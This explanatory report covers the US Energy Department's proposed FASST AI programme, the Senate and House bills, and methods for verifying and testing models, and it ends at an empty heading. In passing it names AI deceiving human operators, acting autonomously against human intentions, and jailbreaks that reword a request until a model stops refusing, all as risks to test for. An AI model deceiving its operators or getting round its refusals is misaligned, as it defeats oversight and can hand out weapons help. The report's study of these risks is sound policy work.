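# AI safety and assurance in the US Energy Department's FASST proposal

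## What was FASST?

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a programme that the US Department of Energy proposed in 2024 to build AI systems for scientific research, energy and national security at its 17 national laboratories. The department divided the work into four "pillars": data, computing, models and applications. AI safety came under the models pillar, officially titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems".

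In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise FASST, including a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI. Congress never passed it, and FASST remained a proposal. The department's next large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, began under a different president in November 2025.

### An energy department with supercomputers and nuclear weapons

Energy supply is only part of the department's work. Manchin, then chair of the Senate energy committee, told a hearing on 7 September 2023 that the department is also the largest federal supporter of research in the physical sciences (Rev transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*). The reason is its history, which *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (Turk, 2023) traces to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. As the war ended, the government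 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that did both open and secret nuclear research for military and peaceful ends. The Energy Department is the commission's successor and still combines civilian and military work, and open and secret research. It looks after nuclear weapons, contains part of the intelligence community and works on the electricity grid.

Most of the research happens at the national laboratories. Contractors run most of them for the government. UT-Battelle, for example, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Turk put the laboratories' workforce at more than 70,000 people, including support staff. The department also has 34 "user facilities", shared scientific instruments such as particle accelerators that outside researchers can use. These facilities produce very large amounts of data.

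The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and for efforts to stop their spread. Its work is one reason the department owns supercomputers. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and weapons scientists have since relied heavily on computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. In the opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), Manchin and Murkowski noted that an NNSA programme provides classified and unclassified computing for this purpose, and credited the NNSA with the world's foremost datasets on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons.

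The department's Office of Science, which pays for civilian research, needs similar machines to simulate things like fusion plasmas and the climate. The two offices jointly led the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which Taylor (2023), in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*, described as nearing its end in the summer of 2023. The project's first product was Frontier, a computer at Oak Ridge that can perform a billion billion calculations a second. Machines of this size can also train large AI models. The weapons data matter to AI safety because people with access to them can tell whether a chatbot's answer to a question about bomb design is correct.

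### From the laboratory workshops to the roadmap

FASST grew out of two rounds of AI workshops that laboratory scientists held in 2019 and 2022. Six laboratories (Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia) led the second round, under the guidance of the Office of Science and the NNSA. Well over a thousand researchers took part across the two rounds.

In the report that followed, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023) argued that the department could not lead if each research group adopted AI in its own way. They called for an integrated initiative across all the laboratories, with campaigns of hundreds of participants each. Much of their case rested on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. ChatGPT reached 100 million users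 while they were compiling the report, and they cited both its popularity and public concern about it as grounds for urgency.

Laboratory staff then took the idea to Congress. Rick Stevens, who heads computing research at Argonne and was one of the report's lead organisers, took part in a Senate-wide briefing in July 2023. Taylor reported that Stevens told a departmental advisory committee the initiative could be several times the size of the exascale project, or more. Stevens also said the department was probably not the right body to lead the monitoring and regulation of AI. The laboratories had their own interest in the outcome, because the exascale project was about to finish. The same advisory committee had warned that uncertainty about what would come next was making the project's staff anxious and might drive many of them to private companies.

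At the Senate hearing on 7 September 2023, Turk said that the department had turned the workshop findings into "a specific proposal for your consideration" and called it Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology. The American Institute of Physics reported the name shortly afterwards in *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*. The plan was still loosely defined. Turk's written testimony does not contain the name, and *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023) outlined only a "possible model" for a national AI project, though Stevens thought it would need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In October 2023 Stevens, Carter and colleagues ended *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, a slide presentation about the workshops, with almost the same title, "Frontiers of AI for Science, Security and Technology".

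On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gave the department several duties that overlapped with the proposal. Helena Fu, director of the department's new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, listed them for a House committee that December (Fu, 2023, *Testimony of Helena Fu*). They included building foundation models with outside partners, helping with adversarial tests of AI systems, and assessing whether people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Fu's office was set up to coordinate such work across the department's programmes and laboratories.

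Turk formally announced FASST at an AI exposition in Washington on 7 May 2024, though Stevens's later slides give the date as 8 May. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, he asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Fu told Axios that FASST would take on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in.

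The department released few details at first, according to AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). The fullest early account came on 29 May, when Stevens gave the advisory committee what he called a sketch of a plan in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (2024). He proposed starting with six AI hubs and three foundation models in the 2026 budget year and reaching twelve of each by 2030. He thought the work would need about 2,000 more staff. Stevens was one of FASST's architects, but the department had not committed to these figures. It published its own roadmap on 16 July 2024.

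### The four pillars

The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024) described FASST as a "national AI capability" that would draw on the laboratories' existing computers, data and staff.

Under the data pillar, the department would turn its scientific records into AI training data. Stevens's target was 1,000 trillion tokens, the small units of text and other data that a model processes. By his figures, Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion.

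Under the computing pillar, the department would build a new generation of energy-efficient supercomputers for AI. Stevens estimated that FASST's models could use all the time on both of the Office of Science's exascale machines, which other scientists also needed.

Under the models pillar, laboratory staff would build foundation models for science, energy and national security, and study how to make such models safe, secure and trustworthy. In May, Axios had likewise reported that researchers would develop models for the department's own missions and examine how models work to learn what makes one trustworthy.

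The applications pillar covered adapting these general models to particular jobs. The department's examples included searching for new battery materials, running the electricity grid and researching fusion. Axios named modernising the nuclear stockpile as another possible early use.

Stevens emphasised safety less than the department did. His summary of the programme in May had the same four parts, but he labelled the third "Models" and set out what trustworthy AI would require only in backup slides at the end. He complained that the government had concentrated on reducing the risks of AI when it should have been investing in AI's advantages. He saw FASST mainly as a way to build things. The department's title for the third pillar gave safety more weight, but the pillar still centred on building models.

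### Evaluation, red-teaming, assurance and testbeds

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, specialists might ask several models the same set of chemistry questions and compare their scores. Red-teaming is less scripted. Testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, perhaps by rewording a request for weapons information until the model stops refusing it. The NNSA was already red-teaming models under the executive order when Turk announced FASST.

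Assurance means having enough evidence to be confident that a system will behave as required in a stated use. Evaluations and red-teaming can supply some of that evidence, but a good score is not enough by itself. A model that summarises physics papers well may still be unfit to help control a reactor, because an operator needs to know how the model behaves when a sensor fails or when conditions differ from those in its training data.

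"Assurance" fairly describes part of FASST's third pillar, though it was never the pillar's official name. The word was in some use at the laboratories. In October 2023 Stevens and colleagues labelled one of the workshop themes "Foundation, Assured AI for scientific knowledge" and called for research towards "trusted, assured AI models". By May 2024 Stevens had relabelled the same theme "Foundation models for scientific knowledge tasks". The term fits only the research on whether models are reliable and secure, not the work of building them.

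Manchin and Murkowski's bill defined a testbed broadly, as any platform, facility or environment in which people can assess the performance, reliability, safety and security of new technologies. A supercomputer with the right software could qualify, and so could a physical model of a power grid. The senators also defined "alignment" as safety research on how to get AI systems to act as people intend. They did not include definitions of evaluation, red-teaming or assurance, so the bill, if enacted, would have left the department some freedom to decide what counted as each.

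### The roadmap and the bill

FASST depended on Congress, which normally funds a federal programme in two steps. It first authorises funding up to a stated sum, then provides the money through a separate appropriation. A programme can therefore be authorised but have no money to spend. Similarly, a president can assign work to a department by executive order but cannot use the order to create new funds. According to AIP, Stevens said in May 2024 that Biden's order gave the department a mandate to pursue FASST's aims, but only with existing appropriations. The day after the roadmap's release, Dabbs (2024) wrote in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the initiative would need millions or even billions of dollars from Congress.

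The roadmap and the Senate bill appeared within a week of each other but were separate documents, and FedScoop's *Energy highlights roadmap for FASST AI program* treats them as such. The roadmap came from the executive branch, set out what the department hoped to do, and had no legal force. Manchin and Murkowski had introduced their bill, S. 4664, on 10 July 2024. It would have given the Secretary of Energy 180 days from enactment to set up the programme.

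The four components in the U.S. Senate bill closely match the department's pillars, and the third is "safe and trustworthy AI models and systems". The senators went further than the department by including at least eight AI research centres at the national laboratories and an AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program. The Secretary would have run this programme in consultation with the heads of the defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence bodies. It would have been part of FASST but separate from the third pillar, although both concerned safety. Duties that appear only in the bill reflect what its sponsors wanted to require, and are weak evidence of what the department had planned.

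On 12 September 2024, Fu's office asked the public how it should use the laboratories and work with outside organisations to carry out FASST. The Department of Energy published the questions as *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024). Replies were due by 11 November. In December, about five weeks before the Biden administration left office, officials reopened the comment period through the department's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024).

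## What did the safety pillar promise?

The department's July 2024 description of the safety pillar was mostly about building models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) quoted the description in its November response to the department's request for information. The aim was to "build, train, test, and validate frontier-class AI models for science", meaning models roughly as capable as the best in existence. The models would learn from the data pillar's datasets until they could "speak the languages of physics, chemistry, and biology", and scientists would use them to make discoveries faster.

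The department addressed safety in the last sentence, writing that developing the models would "also provide insight into the properties of AI systems at scale". That insight would let staff "predict and manage emergent behaviors for safety, security, trustworthiness, and privacy".

An emergent behaviour is something a large model does that its developers did not plan and that smaller versions did not do. Carter and colleagues gave the example of very large models that can take on new tasks with little extra training. They mostly wanted more emergent behaviour, and hoped to demonstrate it in scientific models within ten years, but they also saw a pressing need to understand its risks to society.

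Researchers could try to predict such behaviour by training smaller versions of a model at several sizes, measuring an ability at each size, and extending the trend to the largest version before training it. To manage it, they would have to decide in advance how to respond if a dangerous ability appeared, for example by retraining the model or restricting who can use it. The department's description included no method for predicting such behaviour and no rule for responding to it.

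### A safety programme or a by-product?

It is reasonable to call the pillar a safety programme. The department put safety, security and trustworthiness in the title, and it listed testing and validation alongside building and training. Properly validating every model would have involved a good deal of safety work, even without a separate safety team. Some behaviour appears only in large models, so researchers need access to large models to study it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called this part of FASST "this safety pillar" and related all its recommendations to it.

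The wording better supports the view that safety was an expected by-product. The word "also" implies that knowledge about safety follows from building models. It is hard to check whether the department has delivered "insight" or "ability". A programme designed around safety would normally specify which harms it is meant to prevent, which tests staff will run and what happens to a model that fails. The description specified none of these. In a diagram that May, Stevens had similarly shown "Responsible AI Techniques" as one item of FASST's shared infrastructure, next to the exascale computers and common software, and the foundation models as the product.

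Understanding a model may also not be enough to control it. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, says that many demonstrations of unsafe behaviour are isolated and that remedies do not carry over reliably from one family of models, or one setting, to another. Laboratory staff who learned to manage a chemistry model might therefore have learned little about a commercial chatbot.

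On balance, the safety pillar was a plan to build scientific models, and the department hoped to learn about AI safety in the process. The department also made a real commitment to testing, but only for its own models.

### The Senate bill's five duties

Manchin and Murkowski were more specific. In section 4(a)(2)(D) of the U.S. Senate bill they gave the Secretary of Energy five duties under the matching component, all due within three years of enactment. They set no such deadline for the data, computing or applications components. The Secretary would have had to:

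- develop the mathematics, computer science and engineering that frontier AI needs;
- develop "best-in-class" foundation models and other AI technologies for open science and national security;
- research and deploy "counter-adversarial" AI against threats to critical infrastructure, energy security and nuclear nonproliferation, and against biological and chemical threats;
- establish research across the department on AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness and alignment, including classified and unclassified data platforms;
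- develop capabilities that help agencies and companies release open-science models responsibly, and that keep classified models secure.

The duties on underlying science and on foundation models restate the department's aim of building things. Counter-adversarial AI is harder to classify. The senators described it as AI defending infrastructure, though the phrase could also mean protecting AI systems from tampering. A system that detects an attack on the power grid would have satisfied the senators without making any AI model safer.

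The remaining duties are research on risk and work on responsible release. The research duty is the closest thing to a safety research programme in the main body of FASST, and it covers alignment, which the department's description of the pillar did not mention. It is also easy to meet, because the senators asked the Secretary to establish research efforts, and a small group with a small budget might have been enough. The responsible release duty is more demanding because it requires working tools that people outside the department could readily use, but it would not have let the department stop a company from releasing a model.

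The amended bill that Manchin reported from committee on 21 November 2024 changed this component mostly by adding security. It put "secure" in the component's title, added cyber threats to the counter-adversarial work, and added cybersecurity to the research topics. It also extended responsible release to cover how people operate and manage open-science models afterwards. Tests for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, stayed in the separate AI risk programme.

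### Testing the bill's definitions

The senators defined alignment as work to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions", but did not say whose intentions count. A chatbot that gives a terrorist the help he asks for is behaving in line with a human's intentions, so alignment in this sense does not cover misuse. It also does not cover errors a model makes while doing the task it was given, such as overestimating the strength of an alloy. That may be why the senators listed reliability separately.

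Their definition of a foundation model has five conditions. The model must:

- learn from broad data;
- generally use self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself (by predicting missing words, for example) without human labels;
- have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- be useful in a wide range of contexts;
- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

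Executive Order 14110 had used nearly the same list to define a "dual-use foundation model", a term for models that could be dangerous. Carter and colleagues used a common academic definition that sets no minimum size and includes models whether or not they could be dangerous.

Carter and colleagues expected the laboratories to build prototype foundation models with millions to billions of parameters in their first three years of work, but the borrowed conditions would have excluded most or all of these from the senators' definition as too small. The conditions would also have excluded a large model of battery materials that could not help anyone do serious harm. Read literally, the duty to develop foundation models was a duty to develop potentially dangerous ones. The senators probably did not intend this, and the words "other AI technologies" would have let the department build harmless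 models anyway.

The term "frontier AI" covers "the leading edge of AI research", including models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. It also covers any model with more than one trillion parameters.

The numerical and general tests can conflict over GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Stevens said in May 2024 that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI had not published a figure. If he was right, GPT-4 easily passes the numerical test and always will, even after newer systems far surpass it, because a finished model's parameter count does not change. The general test has a different problem, since no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing models.

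Parameter count is a rough guide to a model's ability. It does not reflect how much data the model learned from or how good the data were, and in some designs only a fraction of the parameters are active for any one input. A model with 400 billion parameters can outperform one with a trillion, although the smaller model could still count as frontier AI under the general test.

These faults would have mattered more in a law that regulated companies. None of the five duties tied a licence or compulsory test to the label "frontier AI", which only helped define the research the Secretary was supposed to support.

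### The House bill's wording

Representative Brandon Williams of New York took a different route in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), H.R. 9671. He proposed to rewrite the law behind an AI research programme that Congress had already given the department in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The bill lists research topics for which the Secretary would have to award funding, and one of them is trustworthy AI. It has three parts:

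- "algorithmic explainability", or ways to show why a system produced a given output;
- methods for finding and reducing bias, meaning systematic error such as consistently worse predictions for one group or region;
- "safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security, and control".

The engineering terms assurance, verification and validation do not appear in the five duties of the U.S. Senate bill, and neither do explainability and bias. Williams did not list alignment among the research topics, but he included counter-adversarial AI and research across the department to understand and reduce AI risks. The Secretary would have coordinated with the commerce and homeland security departments on counter-adversarial AI.

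The House text is more exact about what researchers should study, but its requirements are weaker. The Secretary could have met its trustworthy-AI provision by funding suitable projects, with no three-year deadline, whereas the senators wanted tools that agencies and companies could use. Williams also went beyond research and would have required the Secretary to review the department's own policies on AI risk and align them with the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body.

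### What the laboratories planned to study

The senators required a strategic plan "consistent with" two reports by the national laboratories, one of them the 2023 report by Carter and colleagues, but did not specify the technical work. This requirement is only loosely tied to research on trustworthy AI, because the plan's stated purpose was to advance applications of AI. Still, the 2023 report is the best guide to what that research would have involved.

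Carter and colleagues made little use of the word "assured". They expected "assured, sustainable, auditable" uses of foundation models, for both attack and defence, to become widespread over 20 years, but they put the practical work under other headings, chiefly verification, validation, uncertainty quantification and robustness.

Much of that work concerns surrogate models, which are fast AI substitutes for slow computer simulations. Researchers run the simulation many times, train a model on the inputs and results, and use the model to estimate the result for new inputs. Carter and colleagues reported speedups from 100 times to over a billion times. They also warned that surrogates fail in many ways, most commonly when people use them on "out of distribution" inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

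#### Verification

Verification means checking that a system was built correctly. To verify an ordinary simulation, engineers run the code on a problem whose exact answer they know, then make the calculation finer and check that the error shrinks as the mathematics predicts. An AI model is harder to verify because its behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code.

Carter and colleagues wanted to check every step in building a model, including the data, the training algorithm, the type of model and the way it runs on new hardware. To check the algorithm, for instance, researchers could generate data from a known formula and see whether training recovers it. If it does, but the finished model still performs badly, they can look for the fault in the data or the choice of model.

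A stricter form, formal verification, uses mathematical proof. Engineers write a requirement in logic, such as "this valve never opens while the pump is off", and software searches for a proof that the requirement holds in every permitted situation. Carter and colleagues hoped AI could speed this up for the control systems of weapons, reactors and dams, many of which are old and hard to inspect. An AI system would learn to copy the controller's behavior, and a proof assistant would then check the copy. The proof would not apply in any situation, however rare, where the copy behaves differently from the real controller.

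#### Validation

Validation means checking that a model matches reality closely enough for its intended use. Researchers decide what that use is and how much error they can accept. They keep some measurements out of training, run the model under the same conditions as those measurements, and compare its output with them.

In one example from the report, a Lawrence Livermore team studying laser-driven fusion created neural networks using 30,000 simplified simulations and the results of just 19 real experiments. The team reported that the networks could predict future experiments with significantly lower error than the simulations alone. Predicting a new experiment is better evidence than closely fitting an old one, because nobody can adjust a model to match a result that does not exist yet.

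#### Uncertainty quantification

Uncertainty quantification means attaching a justified margin of error to each prediction. In one common method, called an ensemble, researchers train perhaps 20 versions of a model, each from a different random starting point or sample of the data, and give them all the same input. A wider spread in the predictions suggests a larger margin of error. However, the versions share most of their training data, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

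Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over the possible values of a model's parameters. Researchers use data to shift probability towards the values that fit, then average the predictions over all the plausible values. For a large neural network they can only approximate this calculation, and Carter and colleagues cautioned that the need to save computing time affects the quality of the result. They were also unsure whether methods developed for one kind of network would work on another. Bayesian work on attention-based networks, the kind used in chatbots, was at an early stage.

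Researchers can add a sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input or an assumption and measure how much the prediction changes. This shows them where a small mistake would affect the prediction most.

#### Robustness and qualification

A robust model keeps working when conditions change. Researchers might test this by trying many disturbances of a fixed size, such as a 2% error in a sensor reading. Random disturbances show how the model performs under ordinary faults, while a deliberate search for the worst one shows how it would perform under attack. Attackers can also corrupt the training data, and tests on clean inputs may never reveal the corruption.

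Robustness matters most when AI controls equipment. Carter and colleagues described a future power grid with millions of AI systems making their own decisions. They wrote that in the worst case, one of these systems would be "highly confident but wrong" because its picture of the grid was out of date. They wanted physical limits on what the systems could do.

Carter and colleagues discussed two further safeguards for surrogates. Developers can build physical laws into a model, for example by making it conserve energy, so that some kinds of wrong answer become impossible. They can also "qualify" the model by identifying the kinds of physics in the training data, marking out the range of inputs the data cover, and allowing people to use the model only within that range. Carter and colleagues thought qualification was the crudest approach and perhaps the most effective, though no general technique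 for it existed.

The laboratories also considered a poorly founded certificate worse than none, because it would give people false confidence. They expected it to take three to five years to develop verification and validation methods for the whole process of making an AI model, along with a theory of how models perform outside their training domain. The senators' deadline was three years. The department could have set up the research by then, but on the laboratories' timetable the methods might not have been finished.

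### A worked illustration: when 90% intervals are too narrow

The numbers in this example are invented. Engineers simulate a reactor component, and each run takes a day. They use 1,000 runs to train a surrogate model that estimates the component's peak temperature in less than a second. Each estimate comes with a 90% interval, a range that should contain the simulation's result nine times out of ten.

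To check this, the engineers run the simulation 100 more times under the same range of conditions and keep the results out of training. Only 70 of the 100 results fall inside the surrogate's intervals.

If the intervals worked 90% of the time, the expected count would be 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. A count of 70 is more than six standard deviations too low, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The surrogate is overconfident, and its intervals miss three times as often as they should. Its estimates may still be good on average, so checking only the average error might not have revealed the problem.

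The engineers next look at the 30 misses. If the true temperature was nearly always above the interval, the estimates are too low and need shifting upwards. Suppose instead that the misses are split evenly above and below. The intervals are then centred correctly but too narrow, and the engineers can recalibrate them with a method called conformal prediction:

1. For each of the 100 runs, they divide the size of the surrogate's error by half the width of its interval. A score of 1 means that the true answer was exactly on the edge. The 70 hits score 1 or less, and the 30 misses score more than 1.
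2. They sort the 100 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate 0.9 × (100 + 1) = 90.9, round up to 91 and take the 91st score. Suppose it is 1.6.
4. They make every future interval 1.6 times as wide. An estimate of 600 ± 10 °C becomes 600 ± 16 °C.

To see why this works, suppose the engineers make one more run under the same range of conditions, giving 101 scores. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order. The widened interval contains the true answer if the new score takes one of the first 91 places, which has a probability of 91/101, or about 90%.

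Recalibration widens the intervals to better reflect the uncertainty, but it does not make the estimates more accurate. The engineers should confirm the correction on fresh runs, since they used the original 100 to set it. They should also check different operating conditions separately, because a 90% average could hide a much lower rate near the component's temperature limit. They have compared the surrogate only with the simulation. If the simulation is wrong, the surrogate will reproduce the error, and the engineers can detect it only by measuring the real component.

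The correction also depends on new cases resembling the tested ones. Suppose coolant flowed at 60% to 100% of its normal rate in every run so far, and then a pump failure cuts the flow to 20%. The coolant boils and carries away much less heat. No training run included boiling. The surrogate therefore extends the smooth trend in its data and gives 680 ± 16 °C, while the full simulation gives 900 °C.

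The factor of 1.6 came from errors in runs without boiling, so it doesn't measure errors with boiling. Widening the interval further would be guesswork. The engineers have no test runs at low flow that they could give more weight in the calculation. It is safer to detect that the input is outside the tested range, return to the full simulation and add the new runs to the training data. Carter and colleagues wanted software that would automatically detect when a surrogate had left the range in which people could trust it.

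### How this differs from testing a chatbot for misuse

The engineers in the example can compare the model's output with a correct answer, they know the range of inputs, and their users want the model to work. People who test a general chatbot for misuse have to imagine a user who wants to cause harm and can type anything.

A surrogate should answer accurately, but a chatbot that accurately explains how to make a nerve agent has failed, because it should have refused. Testers therefore need to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, which takes knowledge of weapons as well as statistics.

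A low failure rate also means less when someone is attacking the system. If a chatbot refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests, an attacker can find the wording that worked and reuse it. Conformal prediction doesn't protect against this, because the attacker deliberately chooses inputs unlike those in the test.

The two kinds of testing share a weakness. Schmidt Sciences notes that current evaluations often fail when conditions differ from those in the test, when interactions are long, and when a model uses other software tools. For example, a chatbot that behaves well in a short conversation may behave differently after an hour of using a web browser.

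Some of the models planned for FASST would have needed both kinds of testing. Carter and colleagues proposed a foundation model that could design new molecules, including drugs. Chemists would need to know how often its designs work as predicted, and security staff would need to know whether it could design a poison. They also warned that foundation models for security and medicine could spread harm, and wanted government agencies to develop them jointly. The department's promise to test and validate its models fits the chemists' need better than the security staff's.

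### Laboratory research without FASST

Laboratory staff continued some of this research under other programmes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) lists two papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, one on how robust AI models are and one on how likely they are to be inaccurate. It also hosted a workshop at which national laboratories, universities and companies tried to align their strategies for safe AI.

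Edmon Begoli, director of Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research, leads work on assessing the vulnerabilities of AI systems and testing models under extreme conditions, according to GovCIO Media's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab’s Pioneer Approach to AI*. Prasanna Balaprakash, who contributed to the 2023 report while at Argonne, later moved to Oak Ridge. CI Compass' technical note *Advancing Safe and Trustworthy AI for Science* (April 2025) is about his talk on threats to AI data, models and processes. These accounts show what the laboratories were working on, but they are weak evidence of how well the methods perform.

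The central problem was still open in mid-2025. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), written by participants in a National Science Foundation workshop, states that today's complex AI models come with no safety guarantees for their predictions. It describes the need for safe operation as especially clear in autonomous control systems, a use that had also worried Carter and colleagues. Even if the laboratories had begun the full research programme as soon as the May 2023 report came out, its goals for verification, validation and performance outside the training domain would not have been due until 2026 to 2028.

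## Which dangers would have been tested for, and how?

Section 4(c) of Manchin and Murkowski's U.S. Senate bill, which set out the AI risk programme, covered specific dangers. It would have required the Secretary of Energy to run a "comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" from AI systems, to the extent that this fitted the department's missions.

The Secretary would have had to consult the Secretaries of Homeland Security, Defense and Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence, and the Director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. None of these officials would have had a veto. Commerce housed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose job was to develop tests for advanced models. The senators did not require the Secretary to consult AI companies or outside scientists about the programme,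 or the health department, although their list of risks included biological threats.

The programme would have covered "artificial intelligence systems", not just the very large models that the senators defined as foundation models or frontier AI. Lockwood (2024), who had left one of the department's laboratories to work in the AI industry, pointed out in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* that the "foundation models for science" that the department's experts cited as successes had only a few billion parameters. A minimum size would have excluded a small but dangerous biology model from the programme.

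### From seven risks to nine

The programme's one detailed task was to write a taxonomy, an organised list of the kinds of risk that AI poses to the department's work. The July 2024 text required the list to include seven risks. The version that Manchin reported from committee that November reworded two of the seven and added two more.

| Ability of AI in the July text | Change in the November text |
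|---|---|
| To generate information at a given level of classification | None |
| To help produce nuclear weapons information | None |
| To help produce CBRN, nonproliferation, infrastructure and energy security "threats or hazards" | Drops "hazards"; adds economic and other security threats |
| To help produce malware and other cyber threats that endanger national security | Replaces "threats" with "tactics, techniques, and procedures" |
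| To undermine public trust in AI or in national security | None |
| To deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise act against their goals | None |
| To act with little or no human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions | None |
| (Not in the July text) | To be vulnerable to data compromise by malicious cyber actors |
| (Not in the July text) | To be vulnerable to other emerging or unforeseen risks, as the Secretary determines |

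Much of the list concerns what people could get out of a model. A model trained only on public data can still reveal secrets, because it may combine public facts into a conclusion that the government classifies. Testers would recognise such an answer only if they already knew the secret, so they would need security clearances and somewhere secure to work.

Deception and autonomous action are different because a system could do either even when no user wants to cause harm. The senators' wording here has the same problem as their definition of alignment, because a chatbot that rightly refuses a dangerous request is acting "in opposition to the goals of a human operator". The department would have needed a narrower definition before it could count failures. It would also have needed to distinguish deception from error, since a model may give a false answer by mistake.

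The risk to public trust is the hardest to test for. Staff could survey people before and after they use a system, but trust can fall for good reasons, such as an honest report that a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice.

The November change to the wording of the cyber risk made it easier to test for. Security specialists use "tactics, techniques, and procedures" for the methods attackers are known to use, and testers can check whether a model can carry out a particular method. Dropping "hazards" may have narrowed the CBRN risk, because a hazard can be accidental, while a threat usually implies an enemy.

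The senators also extended the taxonomy to datasets, which fits the new risk of data compromise. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, explained in its response to the department's request for information that models encode their training data. In an attack called model inversion, someone works backwards from a model to recover that data, which could expose classified records if the model was trained on them.

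The last addition would have let the Secretary add risks without a new law, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. But nobody can test for a risk until someone has identified it, and the senators did not require the Secretary to look for new risks at any set interval.

### The House bill's open list

Williams also asked for a taxonomy in the U.S. House bill, but he listed no risks. The Secretary of Energy would have consulted nearly the same officials, with the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in place of the Secretary of Commerce. He also wanted guidance on the "ethical, safe, and responsible conduct" of department-funded research.

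The NIST framework that he wanted the department's policies to match is voluntary guidance on how an organisation should identify, measure and manage AI risks. It applies equally to hiring tools, medical devices and chatbots. It would have helped the department decide who is responsible for a risk and how to record it, but not which questions to ask a model about nuclear weapons.

An open list is easier to keep up to date, and specialists are better placed than legislators to write one. However, the House bill would have let a Secretary who doubted that AI systems could deceive people or act against human intentions leave out both risks. The Senate bill is stronger on this point because it required both to be listed, although listing a risk does not guarantee that anyone will test for it.

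### A duty to list risks, with few rules for testing

Section 4(c) contains little apart from the taxonomy. The senators did not specify how staff should test for any of the nine risks, how bad a result would have to be to require action, or when the work was due. The Secretary would have had 180 days to establish FASST as a whole, but could have met that deadline without testing any models.

The department would have had no power to obtain a company's model. It could have tested its own models, models that anyone can download, and models that companies chose to share. It could also have used a commercial chatbot like any other customer, but testers learn less that way. If the chatbot refuses to answer a question, they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. To find out, they usually need the developer to provide a version without those safeguards.

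The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggested that the department could use its own AI tools to test those built by others, including models beyond the reach of US regulators. That could work for foreign models that are free to download, but not for models their owners keep private.

Under the duty to "mitigate" risks, the department could have fixed its own models but could not have ordered a company to change or delay a product. The bill's responsible release duty has the same weakness.

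It is reasonable to start with a taxonomy, because testers need to know what they are looking for before they choose a method. Any test that Congress wrote into law in 2024 might also have been out of date within a year or two. Elsewhere, the bill provided for some of what testers need, including testbeds and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems). It required the Secretary to seek partnerships with companies and to protect the information they shared. The July text also required the Secretary to report to Congress every year on each programme's progress, findings and spending.

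The defence explains why the senators did not choose the tests themselves, but not why they left out a deadline or a duty to set thresholds. They could have required the Secretary to choose methods and thresholds by a certain date without specifying any in the law. The provision would have given the department a clear mandate to evaluate AI risks but allowed a very weak programme. A separate bill in 2025 proposed a fuller evaluation programme.

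### Question 3(c)

In a September 2024 request for information, the Department of Energy asked the public what considerations should inform its "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests", particularly for CBRN risks. This was question 3(c), one of 16 lettered questions. The NNSA had already begun testing models without FASST.

The question was narrower than the senators' list. Officials did not ask about deception or autonomous action, though respondents could raise either. In Question 3(a), which was also relevant to safety, officials asked how to weigh the scientific benefits of open-sourcing AI models (releasing them for anyone to use and modify) against national security concerns.

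Each respondent could send one document of up to 15 pages and answer any of the questions. The Department of Energy reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest".

Among six responses published by the groups that wrote them, only those from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, answered question 3(c) directly. SIIA's only comment on models was a short endorsement of building them for science. In that part of the document, Lockwood answered only the question about energy efficiency. Mozilla and Public Knowledge brought up red-teaming while arguing for open models. Six responses are too few to represent everyone who wrote in.

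### Four steps for testing a dangerous ability

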